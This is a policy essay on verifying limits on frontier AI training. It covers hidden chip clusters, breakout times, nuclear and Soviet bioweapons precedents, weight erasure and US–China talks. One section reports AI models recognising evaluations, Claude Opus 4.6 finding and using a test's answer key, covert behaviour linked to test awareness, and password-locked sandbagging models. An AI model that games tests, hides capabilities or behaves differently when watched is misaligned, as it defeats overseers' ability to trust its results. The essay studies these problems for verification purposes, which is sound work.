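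Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could also trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster. The real maximum is probably much lower, since the missing chips have many owners and a million of them in one place would need about a gigawatt of power.

Satellites can find a large data centre mainly by its cooling equipment. Ten thousand H100s would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but they give off 10 megawatts of heat, which usually requires cooling towers or large water-cooled machines. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a small building with a row of towers is suspicious.

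| H100-equivalents | Power | What a satellite could see | What it could be mistaken for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Few buildings of its size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or beside the building | A hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 100 kW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units | Many small commercial sites |

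The 10-megawatt limit is based on a single open study, by Joshua Clymer. His program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four misses are too few to determine the limit precisely, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Deliberate concealment would make a facility of any size harder to find. A government could put the chips underground or inside a factory that already had cooling towers. It could generate its own electricity, so no utility company would notice the demand. Chips exchange most of their training data inside the building, so monitoring its internet connection would reveal little. Vibration sensors might pick up the cooling fans of an underground site, but only if someone already suspected the site and could place the sensors nearby. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could fully rule out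 a hidden facility of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger one would be difficult to hide.

### How long hidden chips would need

For a training run, the calculation is

time = FLOP needed ÷ (chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

where utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. An H100 has a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 of them perform 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second, so a run of 10^25 FLOP takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

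| Hidden chips | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 289 days | 8 years | 400 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 145 days |

The amount of computation in the last column is about what Grok 4's training run used. If a dangerous model needed that much computation, sites too small for satellites to recognise would hardly matter at present. A cluster of 1,000 chips would take 40 years, and the chips would wear out long before then.

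These times cover only the final training run. A developer also needs experiments to find settings that work, and if those experiments used four times as much computation as the final run, every time in the table would be five times as long. But a cheating developer could do some of that research legally beforehand. It could also start from an existing model, much as Iran could have started from uranium already enriched to 20%.

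The hidden site becomes more dangerous as methods improve, because the same number of chips can reach the forbidden capability sooner. This progress also forces negotiators to keep lowering the ceiling. The table below assumes that the capability takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP today and that this requirement falls by a factor of three each year, or six in the last column.

| Years from now | FLOP needed | Time for 10,000 hidden chips | Chips needed to break out within a year | The same, if methods improve sixfold a year |
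|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10^26 | 4 years | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 16 months | 13,000 | 6,600 |
| 2 | 5.6 × 10^25 | 161 days | 4,400 | 1,100 |
| 3 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 54 days | 1,500 | 180 |
| 4 | 6.2 × 10^24 | 18 days | 490 | 31 |

Inspectors today would have to rule out hidden clusters of 40,000 chips to guarantee a year's breakout time. Satellites should be able to find clusters of that size if nobody has disguised them. The threshold falls below 10,000 chips after about 15 months if AI methods improve threefold a year, and after about nine months if they improve sixfold. Inspectors would then be looking for buildings that resemble hospitals and supermarkets. Controlling new chips from the factory onwards would stop the hidden stock from growing, but the chips already hidden would still become more useful as methods improved.

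Nuclear negotiators did not have this problem, because the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not shrink each year. They also knew roughly what that amount was, but nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a dangerous model. The Arms Control Association thinks Iran would probably have wanted several bombs before breaking out, because a single untested one would have been of limited use. But a government needs to train a dangerous model only once, because it can then copy the weights.

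### Breaking out in the open

A government could also expel the inspectors and use its declared chips. Everyone would notice, but the run would be much faster. A million H100s, if their owner could link them, would perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about 14 days.

To make an open breakout take a year, the agreement would have to leave each party no more than about 40,000 of the world's 20.2 million chips capable of training. The Iran deal lengthened breakout time by taking most of the centrifuges out of service. The closest equivalent for AI would be the switch to inference-only chips under the hardwired pause. Sealing the existing chips in their racks would add very little time, but dismantling the clusters and storing the chips far from any suitable power supply could add months.

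### The case for a lower threshold

If a pause stopped development just short of dangerous capabilities, a cheat would need only a little more training to reach them. A lower threshold would give more warning. Suppose a dangerous model takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP in total to train, and a cheat can continue training a permitted one. With 10,000 hidden chips, the remaining training would take 289 days if the largest permitted model had already had 4 × 10^26 FLOP, but more than three years if it had had only 10^26.

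Stronger models also help researchers build their successors, so the last part of the progress toward a dangerous model may take less time than an equal part earlier. This makes breakout time hard to estimate, which is another reason for a wide margin. If the dangerous model needed only a third of the expected computation, a planned breakout time of three years would shrink to one year, and a planned time of one year would shrink to four months.

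However, a threshold below the present frontier would be less effective than these figures suggest, because a cheat could start from published weights or from a secretly kept model more advanced than the agreement allowed.

Lower thresholds are also harder to police. With a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would need almost eight years to exceed it. With a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, the same cluster would need 29 days, and a cluster of 100 chips would need less than ten months. Inspectors would have to search for far more sites, including many that look ordinary from outside.

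This objection is weaker if the legal ceiling is far below the compute needed to train a dangerous model. In the example, 1,000 hidden chips could break a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP within a month but would still need 40 years to train a dangerous model. Inspectors could tolerate missing that violation if they found the large clusters. But small illegal runs could help a cheat develop more efficient methods, which would shorten the time needed to reach a dangerous model. A rival that discovered several such runs might reasonably doubt that they were the only ones. A low ceiling therefore gives more time to respond to a serious violation, but it also means that more small violations go undetected.

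### What the warning is worth

Breakout time is useful only to the extent that others notice the violation early and act on it. If a run on 100,000 hidden chips took 145 days and a rival found the chips after 40, the rival would have 105 days left to act. If it never found them, it would have no warning, however long the run took.

Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House official, wrote that the one-year breakout time in the Iran deal was meant to allow time for an international response. Governments ended up having much more than a year. Iran told the IAEA about its early breaches in advance, and inspectors reported on them. The European governments waited six years before they used the snapback, and during that time Iran's breakout time fell from about a year to probably less than a week. Governments also disagreed about who was to blame. According to a United Nations record, China's delegate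 told the Security Council that the American withdrawal had caused the dispute, and that the US policy of "maximum pressure" had denied Iran the deal's economic benefits and "left Iran with no choice" but to reduce its compliance.

An AI agreement would probably have to work much faster. In the example, if inspectors took 30 days to gain access and governments argued for another 30, only 45 days would remain. An embargo on new chips would not stop a training run on chips already installed. Cutting off the site's electricity would stop it, but that would require the host government's consent or the use of force. The strikes on Iran damaged its enrichment plants but also left inspectors unable to say where the uranium was.

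The rival could instead resume its own training. If it had an equally large cluster and started on day 100, it would finish 100 days after the cheat did. That might be an adequate response if the main danger were falling permanently behind, but if the danger were that nobody could control such a model, the response would create a second one.

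## Capabilities that leave no physical trace

Four things would help a state break out of an agreement but, unlike a hidden cluster of chips, occupy no building and give off no heat. Inspectors could search every data centre in a country and still not know whether its government had any of these things.

| What a search cannot settle | Indirect evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
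| Knowledge of better training methods | Code run on monitored chips; models that are better than their declared computation explains; researchers who stop publishing | Methods that a developer has found but not yet used where inspectors can see |
| Copies of a model's weights | Records of the data leaving the site where the model was trained | Copies made before the records began, or carried out on a disk |
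| Abilities a model does not show in tests | Extra training that brings out hidden skills; differences between behaviour in tests and in ordinary use | Abilities that no tester looked for |
| Research in progress | Staff, hiring, spending and rented computing power | Small projects at secret sites |

### The Biological Weapons Convention

Biological weapons pose a similar problem, because a few microbes can be grown into a large stock and most of the equipment has peaceful uses. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972 and in force since 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons, but it has no inspectors. In *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg (2014) told Congress that a British draft included on-site verification and a ban on research. The United States and the Soviet Union removed both from the final text. The ban depends on purpose,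 so a member may keep anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb.

The United States ended its biological weapons programme in 1969. The Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its own at the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet programme eventually had 40 to 50 facilities, many of them under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. According to *Biopreparat*, from the Federation of American Scientists, about half the organisation's staff worked on new weapons and the other half on cures, so its civilian cover was partly true. Seven or eight plants were ready to start making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. These plants gave the Soviet Union a short breakout time, and an inspector looking only for finished weapons could have missed their purpose.

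Outsiders learned about the Soviet biological weapons programme from an accident and from people who left it. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but Matthew Meselson and colleagues later showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. The decisive evidence came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Soviet research institute, defected to Britain. By then the Soviet Union had been violating the Biological Weapons Convention for as long as the treaty had been in force.

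American and British leaders and officials raised the Soviet biological weapons programme with Moscow as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev knew about it and denied it. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it in 1992, and that September Russia agreed with the United States and Britain to open its military biological sites, an arrangement known as the Trilateral Process. Leitenberg blames Russian negotiators for the failure of the talks, which ended in 1996. Foreigners gained access to the Biopreparat sites, largely through American and European programmes that helped convert them to civilian work, but the three main military laboratories stayed closed to them.

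Large gaps remain in what is known about the Soviet biological weapons programme, despite a confession and several defectors. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, notes that almost all of this knowledge comes from people in the programme's civilian part, who were not cleared to know about high-level decisions. The official records are still classified. A book by Leitenberg and Zilinskas calls the situation "ambiguous and unsatisfactory", according to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

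Without inspections, the United States also could not prove its own compliance. After 1969, American agencies used a double agent to falsely tell Moscow that a secret American weapons programme was continuing. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials that the deception did not affect the Soviet decision to cheat. According to FAS's account of the book, it may have reinforced the Soviets' existing belief that the programme continued. Washington had no good way to correct that belief.

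In the 1990s, members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and investigations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not make cheating much easier to detect and would expose defence and commercial secrets. Since the 2022 review conference, a working group has been discussing verification and other measures. By late August 2026, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of its draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). But they were still discussing what a further group on verification should cover and whether any arrangements could be legally binding. The working group's last session is scheduled for 7–11 December 2026.

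This record shows how badly a ban without inspection can fail, but it doesn't show that inspection would have failed too. Inspectors with a right to enter Soviet laboratories would at least have made the deception harder. CBW Events also credits the convention with a major part in preventing the wide spread of biological weapons. The weapons' limited military usefulness may explain some of that restraint, since an army can't easily control where an infection goes.

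### Whether knowledge fades

If people forget how to build something, a long ban may become easier to keep. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons could, in a sense, be uninvented. They interviewed designers at the American weapons laboratories, who described tacit knowledge, skills learned over years of practice and not written in any manual. If a generation passed without designing or testing weapons, a country that wanted them again would have to reinvent much of the craft.

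They also compared how long countries took to build their first bombs. Spies had given the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, but the Soviets still took about four years to test a copy. Britain took more than five years after deciding in 1947 to build a bomb, although British scientists had worked on the American one. The Los Alamos laboratory had succeeded little more than two years after it opened. This comparison probably overstates the role of tacit knowledge, because the Soviet Union and Britain also had to build factories to make the nuclear material.

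A later case supports the argument. In the 2000s the United States needed a new supply of a warhead material code-named Fogbank, but it had kept few records of how to make it, and most of the people who knew had left. Recovering the process took years and cost tens of millions of dollars.

Knowledge in AI is more durable because much of it is written as code. A training program repeats the same steps whether or not anyone remembers why they work. Published code and papers would survive a ban, just as American technical reports, which the Soviet programme copied, survived the end of the American programme. Some knowledge is still tacit, such as how to choose which experiments to run, notice early that training is going wrong, and keep tens of thousands of chips working together. Developers differ greatly in how much computation they need for the same result, which suggests that publications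 do not contain everything. Old code also stops working as chips and other software change.

A model that can do research would preserve much more. Its skill in writing and repairing training code does not fade while its weights are stored on a disk, and a government can run as many copies as its chips allow. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument therefore applies fairly well to a pause that begins while human researchers are still essential, but much less well to one that begins after models have learned to do most of their work.

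New methods are also hard to detect while researchers are developing them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study which found that about half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing capacity than eight H100s, or around 10^21 FLOP in total. Eight H100s at 40% of peak speed could do that much computation in less than four days, and the MIRI draft treaty would let anyone own 16 without registering them. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to find out which are worth using.

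When researchers stop publishing on a subject, that can be a clue that they are working on it in secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. This clue is weaker in AI, because companies already keep their best methods secret for commercial reasons.

### Copies of weights

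A terabyte of model weights takes a little over two hours to copy through a connection of one gigabit per second. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep a model's weights inside one data centre and watching that site closely. Inspectors could also limit how much data leaves the site. At one megabyte per second, copying a terabyte would take almost 12 days, but the connection could still carry text answers to about 5,000 users at once, if each received 200 bytes a second. Half a million users would need 100 times the capacity, and a thief who could use all of it could copy the weights in less than three hours.

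A limit also has to cover less obvious ways of getting information out. The recording device that Cankaya and colleagues propose would remove messages hidden in the timing of signals or in the routing information attached to data, but it would not stop an engineer from leaving with a disk.

Suppose the parties agree to destroy a model. The owner can use a proof of secure erasure, a procedure in which a device demonstrates that it has overwritten its memory. The first version designed to work through software alone, from 2010, has four steps:

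1. The inspectors' computer sends the device random data that is as large as the device's whole memory.
2. The device stores the data, which overwrites whatever was there before.
3. It calculates a short fingerprint of the data, using the last bits it received as the key.
4. The inspectors' computer makes the same calculation and compares the results.

The device can't start the calculation early, because the key arrives last. It can't compress random data either. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so if 10 gigabytes of weights remained, it would have room for only 70 gigabytes of the random data and could not calculate the right fingerprint.

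A cheating device could send the random data to another machine and return that machine's answer. Most early designs therefore assume that the device has no outside contact during the test. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) showed that the device can have outside contact as long as the connection is relatively slow. The inspectors time the device's answers, and a device that relies on an outside helper answers too late.

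These methods are still far from ready for AI data centres. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) tested seven of them on three tiny computers of the kind used in household devices. The methods worked, though they could take several seconds on slow devices. But the device with the most memory had only 440 kilobytes, and an H100 has about 180,000 times as much. Some of the designs that account for outside helpers guarantee the erasure of only part of the memory, for example 90%, which could leave 8 gigabytes intact on an H100. None of the methods aims to defeat a specialist who takes the hardware apart to recover old data.

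Even a perfect proof of erasure covers only the device that the inspectors test. The owner could erase 10,000 chips in front of them and keep a copy of the weights on one disk elsewhere. The proof is much more useful if inspectors have watched the site since before training began, because they can compare the devices they erase with a record of everything that left. No such record exists for a model trained before the agreement.

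### What a test can establish

Passing a test shows that a model has an ability, but failing is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the question may have been badly worded or the model may have lacked a tool that a real user would give it. Small samples also miss rare successes. If a model fails 300 independent attempts at a dangerous task, its true success rate could still be as high as 1%, and at that rate a user would succeed about ten times in 1,000 attempts. Test results therefore set a lower bound on what a model can do. Scher writes that nobody can currently establish an upper bound.

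Models that recognise tests make the problem worse. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The chance that a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use ranged from 76% to 89%, while guessing would give 50%. In each family of closed models, the newest did best.

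Li and colleagues asked each model directly and chose the questions that drew its best answers, so these figures measure how well a model can recognize a test when asked. A model might not notice a test on its own. The figures also depend on which model wrote the transcripts, because every model they compared rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use.

*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence from ordinary tests too. In a test of web research, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 guessed which test it was taking, found the answer key and used it. Anthropic also examined its models' internal activity and found signs that they thought they were being tested in about 26% of the problems in a popular programming test, but in less than 1% of real conversations. OpenAI and Apollo Research found that a model acted covertly more often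 when they suppressed its reasoning about being tested, which is stronger evidence that recognising a test changes behaviour.

Even if a model recognises a test, an agreement can still use the test to show that the model can do something, because recognising a test does not create the skill (unless the model has found the answers). The test may not reliably show that a model stays below some limit. Vishwarupe and colleagues give the example of a model that schemes in 5% of test runs, where the limit is 10%. If the test suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the true rate in use is 25%, and running the same test more often would not reveal this.

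A government under a cap would have a reason to create this gap deliberately. It could train a model to fail dangerous tasks unless the user typed a secret phrase. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues built such models in 2024 and found that training on a few good demonstrations often restored the hidden skill. Inspectors should therefore be allowed to train a model further as well as prompt it. Further training would raise the lower bound on the model's known capabilities, but only for skills the inspectors knew to look for. They would also need to confirm that the model they tested was the one in use.

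### Verifying limits on research

The MIRI draft treaty would ban some research as well as large training runs. Scher lists 28 ways to check or support such a ban but doesn't settle exactly what it should prohibit.

Inspectors would check the code of training runs on monitored chips for new methods. This would be useful because a group could develop a method secretly on a few chips, but using it on a large monitored cluster would reveal it. Software could also look for experiments by measuring how chips use power and memory, though a permitted experiment may look much like a forbidden one.

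The rules for staff would be more intrusive. Scher roughly estimates that tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. Inspectors could also monitor researchers' work computers and be based permanently at AI companies, as American nuclear inspectors have been at power plants since 1978. Whistleblowers could receive rewards and asylum for their families. A US financial regulator already gives informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

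Developers would also have to keep records of their training data. An agreement might, for example, cap computer code at 5% of that data to make models less useful for AI research. Methods for proving which data a model was trained on need more work, and defining what counts as an improvement in data would be hard.

To control model use, programs could scan users' requests and models' answers for forbidden research, or chips could run only models on an approved list. Users might disguise their requests, and locks like the chip restriction have a poor record on films and music. Scanning every request would give a government a powerful tool for surveillance. Scher acknowledges that some of these measures could help a government suppress political opponents or legitimate research.

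Scher's confidence does not extend to secret data centres. Code reviews and scanning work only on chips that inspectors know about, and research needs far fewer chips than a frontier training run. At present a secret project also needs skilled people, who might talk, but once models can do most of the research, it may need only chips and a copy of the weights. Scher relies mainly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find secret projects.

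The Soviet case suggests how slow those methods can be. Biopreparat employed many people who could have exposed it, but Pasechnik didn't defect until more than 17 years after the treaty was signed. Whistleblowers would probably come forward sooner in an open society with rewards and legal protection, but rivals may have less need of them there.

Still, a ban could slow research even where it failed to stop it. Investors would withdraw, companies would mostly obey the law, and researchers would risk prison. Scher guesses that the effort spent on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative.

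### Limiting what can be observed

A sceptic could object that if a government can hide its AI methods, weights and research, a ban on these would restrain only the states that choose to obey it.

When a capability leaves no physical trace, the usual answer is that an agreement can limit something else the danger depends on. Inspectors in Iran could count centrifuges and weigh uranium, even though they could not see what Iran's engineers knew. The UN Scientific Advisory Board makes the same argument about computation.

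This reply works only if secret research doesn't reduce the compute needed for training too quickly. Suppose a dangerous model takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train today, and an agreement sets the ceiling at a tenth of that. If secret research tripled training efficiency every year, it would use up the tenfold margin in about two years. If a ban cut research effort to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, the margin would last about 21 years. Progress may not be proportional to effort, and copies of a capable model could replace many of the missing researchers. Still, the example shows why Scher and colleagues want to limit research even though the limit can't be fully verified.

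The reply fails when a party already has the dangerous model. Someone with stolen weights needs only a small cluster to run the model, and a limit on training would not stop them. Governments therefore have to act before such a model exists, or keep its weights from leaving a site that inspectors already watch.

Controlling a necessary input also fails when the input becomes too common. Efforts to limit biological weapons have had this problem from the start. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview* points out that any country with a large drug industry has equipment and expertise that could support a weapons programme. Limiting fermentation tanks would restrict vaccine makers long before it stopped a small weapons laboratory. The chips needed for frontier AI training are much scarcer, but as methods improve, limits on computation could eventually face a similar problem.

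Verification can work without detecting every violation. A government considering a secret project has to think about defectors, leaks and accidents over many years, and even a moderate chance of exposure may deter it. This depends on the consequences of exposure. The Soviet Union kept its biological weapons programme running after Pasechnik defected, partly because the Biological Weapons Convention gave other countries no right to demand inspections and set no automatic penalties.

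## Whether the United States and China would accept such limits

Two rivals can both want a limit and still fail to agree on one, because inspectors who see enough to confirm that a state is complying may also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency–security trade-off and argue that it is the main obstacle to arms control. In their view, fear of cheating cannot by itself explain why arms control is rare, since a state can remove that fear by giving inspectors enough access.

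### How much inspection is enough

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could arm in secret and the other wants to prevent it. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the first state has no reason to cheat if

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λ* × *G* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that inspectors detect an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the most the deal can offer the first state for complying, *G* is what that state would gain from success, and *k* is the cost of trying.

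Suppose *S* is 20, *G* is 100 and *k* is 2. If a secret effort has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period, inspectors have to catch at least a third of the unfinished efforts. If the chance is 20%, they have to catch 88%. Suppose also that inspections able to catch more than 60% would reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. An agreement is then possible when the chance of success is 10%, with detection anywhere between 33% and 60%, but not when it is 20%. Better training methods would likewise make an AI agreement harder to reach, because they raise the chance that a small hidden cluster succeeds.

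Iraq is their clearest case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, planning to resume them once sanctions ended, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The office responsible for hiding the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him, so giving inspectors full access could have led to his death. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

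States may resist inspection to hide weakness as well as strength. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspection of its forces partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. If France had found out, it might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The naval treaties avoided this problem because other countries could count battleships without on-site inspections.

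The INF Treaty shows how changing the verification method can help countries reach agreement. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere, at any time, then concluded that it could not accept them on its own soil. The two sides agreed after American officials devised the factory-gate sensor used at Votkinsk, which did not reveal the technical details of permitted missiles.

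Three sets of cases can't establish how often this trade-off decides the outcome. A government may also refuse a limit because it expects to win the race. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a state that wants superiority should prefer to get it at the lowest cost. That is less persuasive for AI, because companies hope to earn a great deal from the same models that worry their rivals, so money spent on the race may also bring a return. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes this as a general dilemma for limits on technology with both civilian and military uses.

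### Data centres, weights and military secrets

By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, inspection is least dangerous where civilian firms own the sites and keep few other secrets there. Civilian firms own most large American data centres. Chinese companies own data centres too, but China is a more closed state, so the same inspection may reveal more that its government wants to hide. Inspectors in either country could learn how a site is powered, cooled and guarded and how its network is laid out, all of which would help someone disable or rob it.

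An accurate count of chips could do harm. If it showed that China had fewer usable chips than Washington believed, American officials might decide they could win by tightening export controls. China would then be in the same position as Britain with its empty stores.

Model weights are a harder case, since an inspector could copy them. Lawfare, a national-security publication, suggests "privacy-preserving" computation, which would show inspectors only the result of an agreed program and proof that it ran on the right data. This could be done in the jointly trusted data centre that Harack and colleagues recommend. It would ease the trade-off, but each side would still have to trust the machines.

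Armies will not want outsiders monitoring their computing. Harack and colleagues expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. A limit on training doesn't need such rules, but it must cover military data centres in some way, because otherwise they would be the obvious place for a forbidden training run. One compromise would be to meter their electricity and restrict the links between groups of chips, without inspecting the computations. This would still reveal to a rival roughly how much computing an army uses.

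### American positions

Cankaya and colleagues quote Vice President Vance, who was asked about pausing dangerous AI development and said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. Advocates of verification want to be able to determine whether China would.

The employees' letter of July 2026 asked for the capacity to pace automated AI research, not for an immediate halt. IFP turned this idea into recommendations that the US government use its dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities, and to prepare ways of verifying them. IFP describes the aim as "option value", meaning that the two countries could make an agreement later without committing to one now. The preparation would require little of either country compared with a pause, but it would not bind either government to anything.

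In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that AI companies first embed outside evaluators, who would work inside the companies and could watch a model being developed instead of testing it only when it is finished. The companies would then coordinate the pace of progress, and governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it.

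China would have little reason to rely on evaluators whom American companies admit and could presumably dismiss. But by working with these evaluators, the companies would learn how much an outsider has to see to confirm a claim, and how to keep that outsider from leaking secrets. It is safer for them to make mistakes while learning this with an American evaluator than with a Chinese inspector.

The sceptics doubt that any preparation would be enough. David Trachtenberg of the National Institute for Public Policy, a former Pentagon official, writes about arms control in general in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025). He argues that meaningful agreements are impossible because the United States wants to preserve the international order, while China and Russia want to change it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has argued that global controls on AI would be impractical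 because governments looking for an advantage would not comply.

Trachtenberg is right that a shared word can hide a disagreement. In December 2026 the Pentagon official Elbridge Colby said that the United States sought "strategic stability" with China, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Chinese officials use the same phrase, and the two governments may mean different things by it. But the United States and the Soviet Union also had opposed aims, and they destroyed 2,692 missiles under each other's supervision. The parties don't need the same goals if monitoring is good enough. Trachtenberg's argument is stronger when monitoring is poor, because a state that wants to overturn the existing order gains more from successful cheating.

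Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers behind the security consultancy Gladstone AI, don't expect a treaty but think a deal might be possible in an emergency. If they are right, the case for preparing is stronger, because Harack and colleagues think adequate verification of data centres would take five years of serious work, which is longer than governments would have in an emergency.

### Chinese positions

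Dong Ting, a fellow at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, wrote the August 2026 article *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* shortly after Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in its tests. Her colleague Xiao Qian wrote the essay "AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters", which appears in a collection the centre published (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*).

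China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said in September that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, and that China was also willing to talk to the United States directly (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)).

More detail came from Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November US–China AI dialogue will discuss"), it listed three subjects for the talks:

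- how to classify risks, including what counts as a "major risk"
- which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't
- how to bring more countries into the discussion

According to the account, later coordination is impossible if the two sides can't agree on what a major risk is. None of the three subjects is a limit on training, though the second includes consequences for failing to report, which every verified agreement needs.

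American critics suspect that Beijing will use talks as a pretext for complaining about export controls. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* says this may be true, and notes that foreign ministry officials, not technical experts, led the Chinese delegation at an unproductive round in Geneva in 2024. It adds that AI has changed a great deal since then. China could also want the controls lifted and still be sincerely concerned about safety, and it might ask for chip sales, among other things, in return for accepting a limit.

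### A joint paper on verification

On 24 November 2026, twelve researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) through the Safe AI Forum, which promotes international cooperation on AI safety. The researchers include Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong from China and Jeffrey Ding from the United States. The paper draws on past cooperation to examine what the two countries could verify and the limits of that verification.

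China already allows international nuclear inspections, which offer one precedent. According to *Local detours on a narrow path*, the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out treaty-based inspections there alongside two Chinese regulators, both within Party-led ministries. The regulators aren't independent, but the arrangement still provides technical checks. It covers civilian nuclear work, so it is better evidence that China could accept inspectors at a commercial data centre than at a military one.

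Shih and colleagues also discuss how to turn a broad goal into a claim that someone can check. For example, the goal "nobody trains a dangerous model" could become the claim "these 10,000 chips performed no training run above 10^24 FLOP between January and March." Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives other examples, such as that a model in use is the same one that passed certain tests, or that training follows agreed code and data. Amodo is building verification tools and wants governments to say which claims matter most, since some tools can check only one claim.

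The paper then considers three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. The methods covered earlier divide along roughly these lines.

| Approach | How it might check the 10,000 chips | Main difficulty for a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Inspectors visit the site, read its records and interview staff | People may see too much, or the host may mislead them |
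| Proof | The owner matches hashes to its records, and trusted computers repeat a sample of the work | The methods are not yet reliable against a state |
| Infrastructure | Power sensors, network devices or secure chips limit or record what the hardware can do | Each side may suspect equipment that the other built |

Because of the third difficulty, Shih and colleagues pay attention to research that both sides can trust. If American and Chinese engineers designed a power sensor together and each country took apart randomly chosen units, neither would have to accept the other's word that the sensor contained no hidden transmitter. Shih and colleagues say their methods vary in maturity and need more tests, and neither government has adopted the paper.

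### Diplomacy in 2026

As of early December 2026, the United States and China have not agreed to any limit on AI training. They have agreed to talk and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May. In September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, led a first AI dialogue as part of trade negotiations. At a summit in Washington later that month, the two presidents agreed on the warning channel and on another dialogue in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump refused to go further, saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop American progress because America was ahead.

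In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked what would count as an incident and who would be at each end of the channel. Handling a stolen model would require very different people from handling a market crash.

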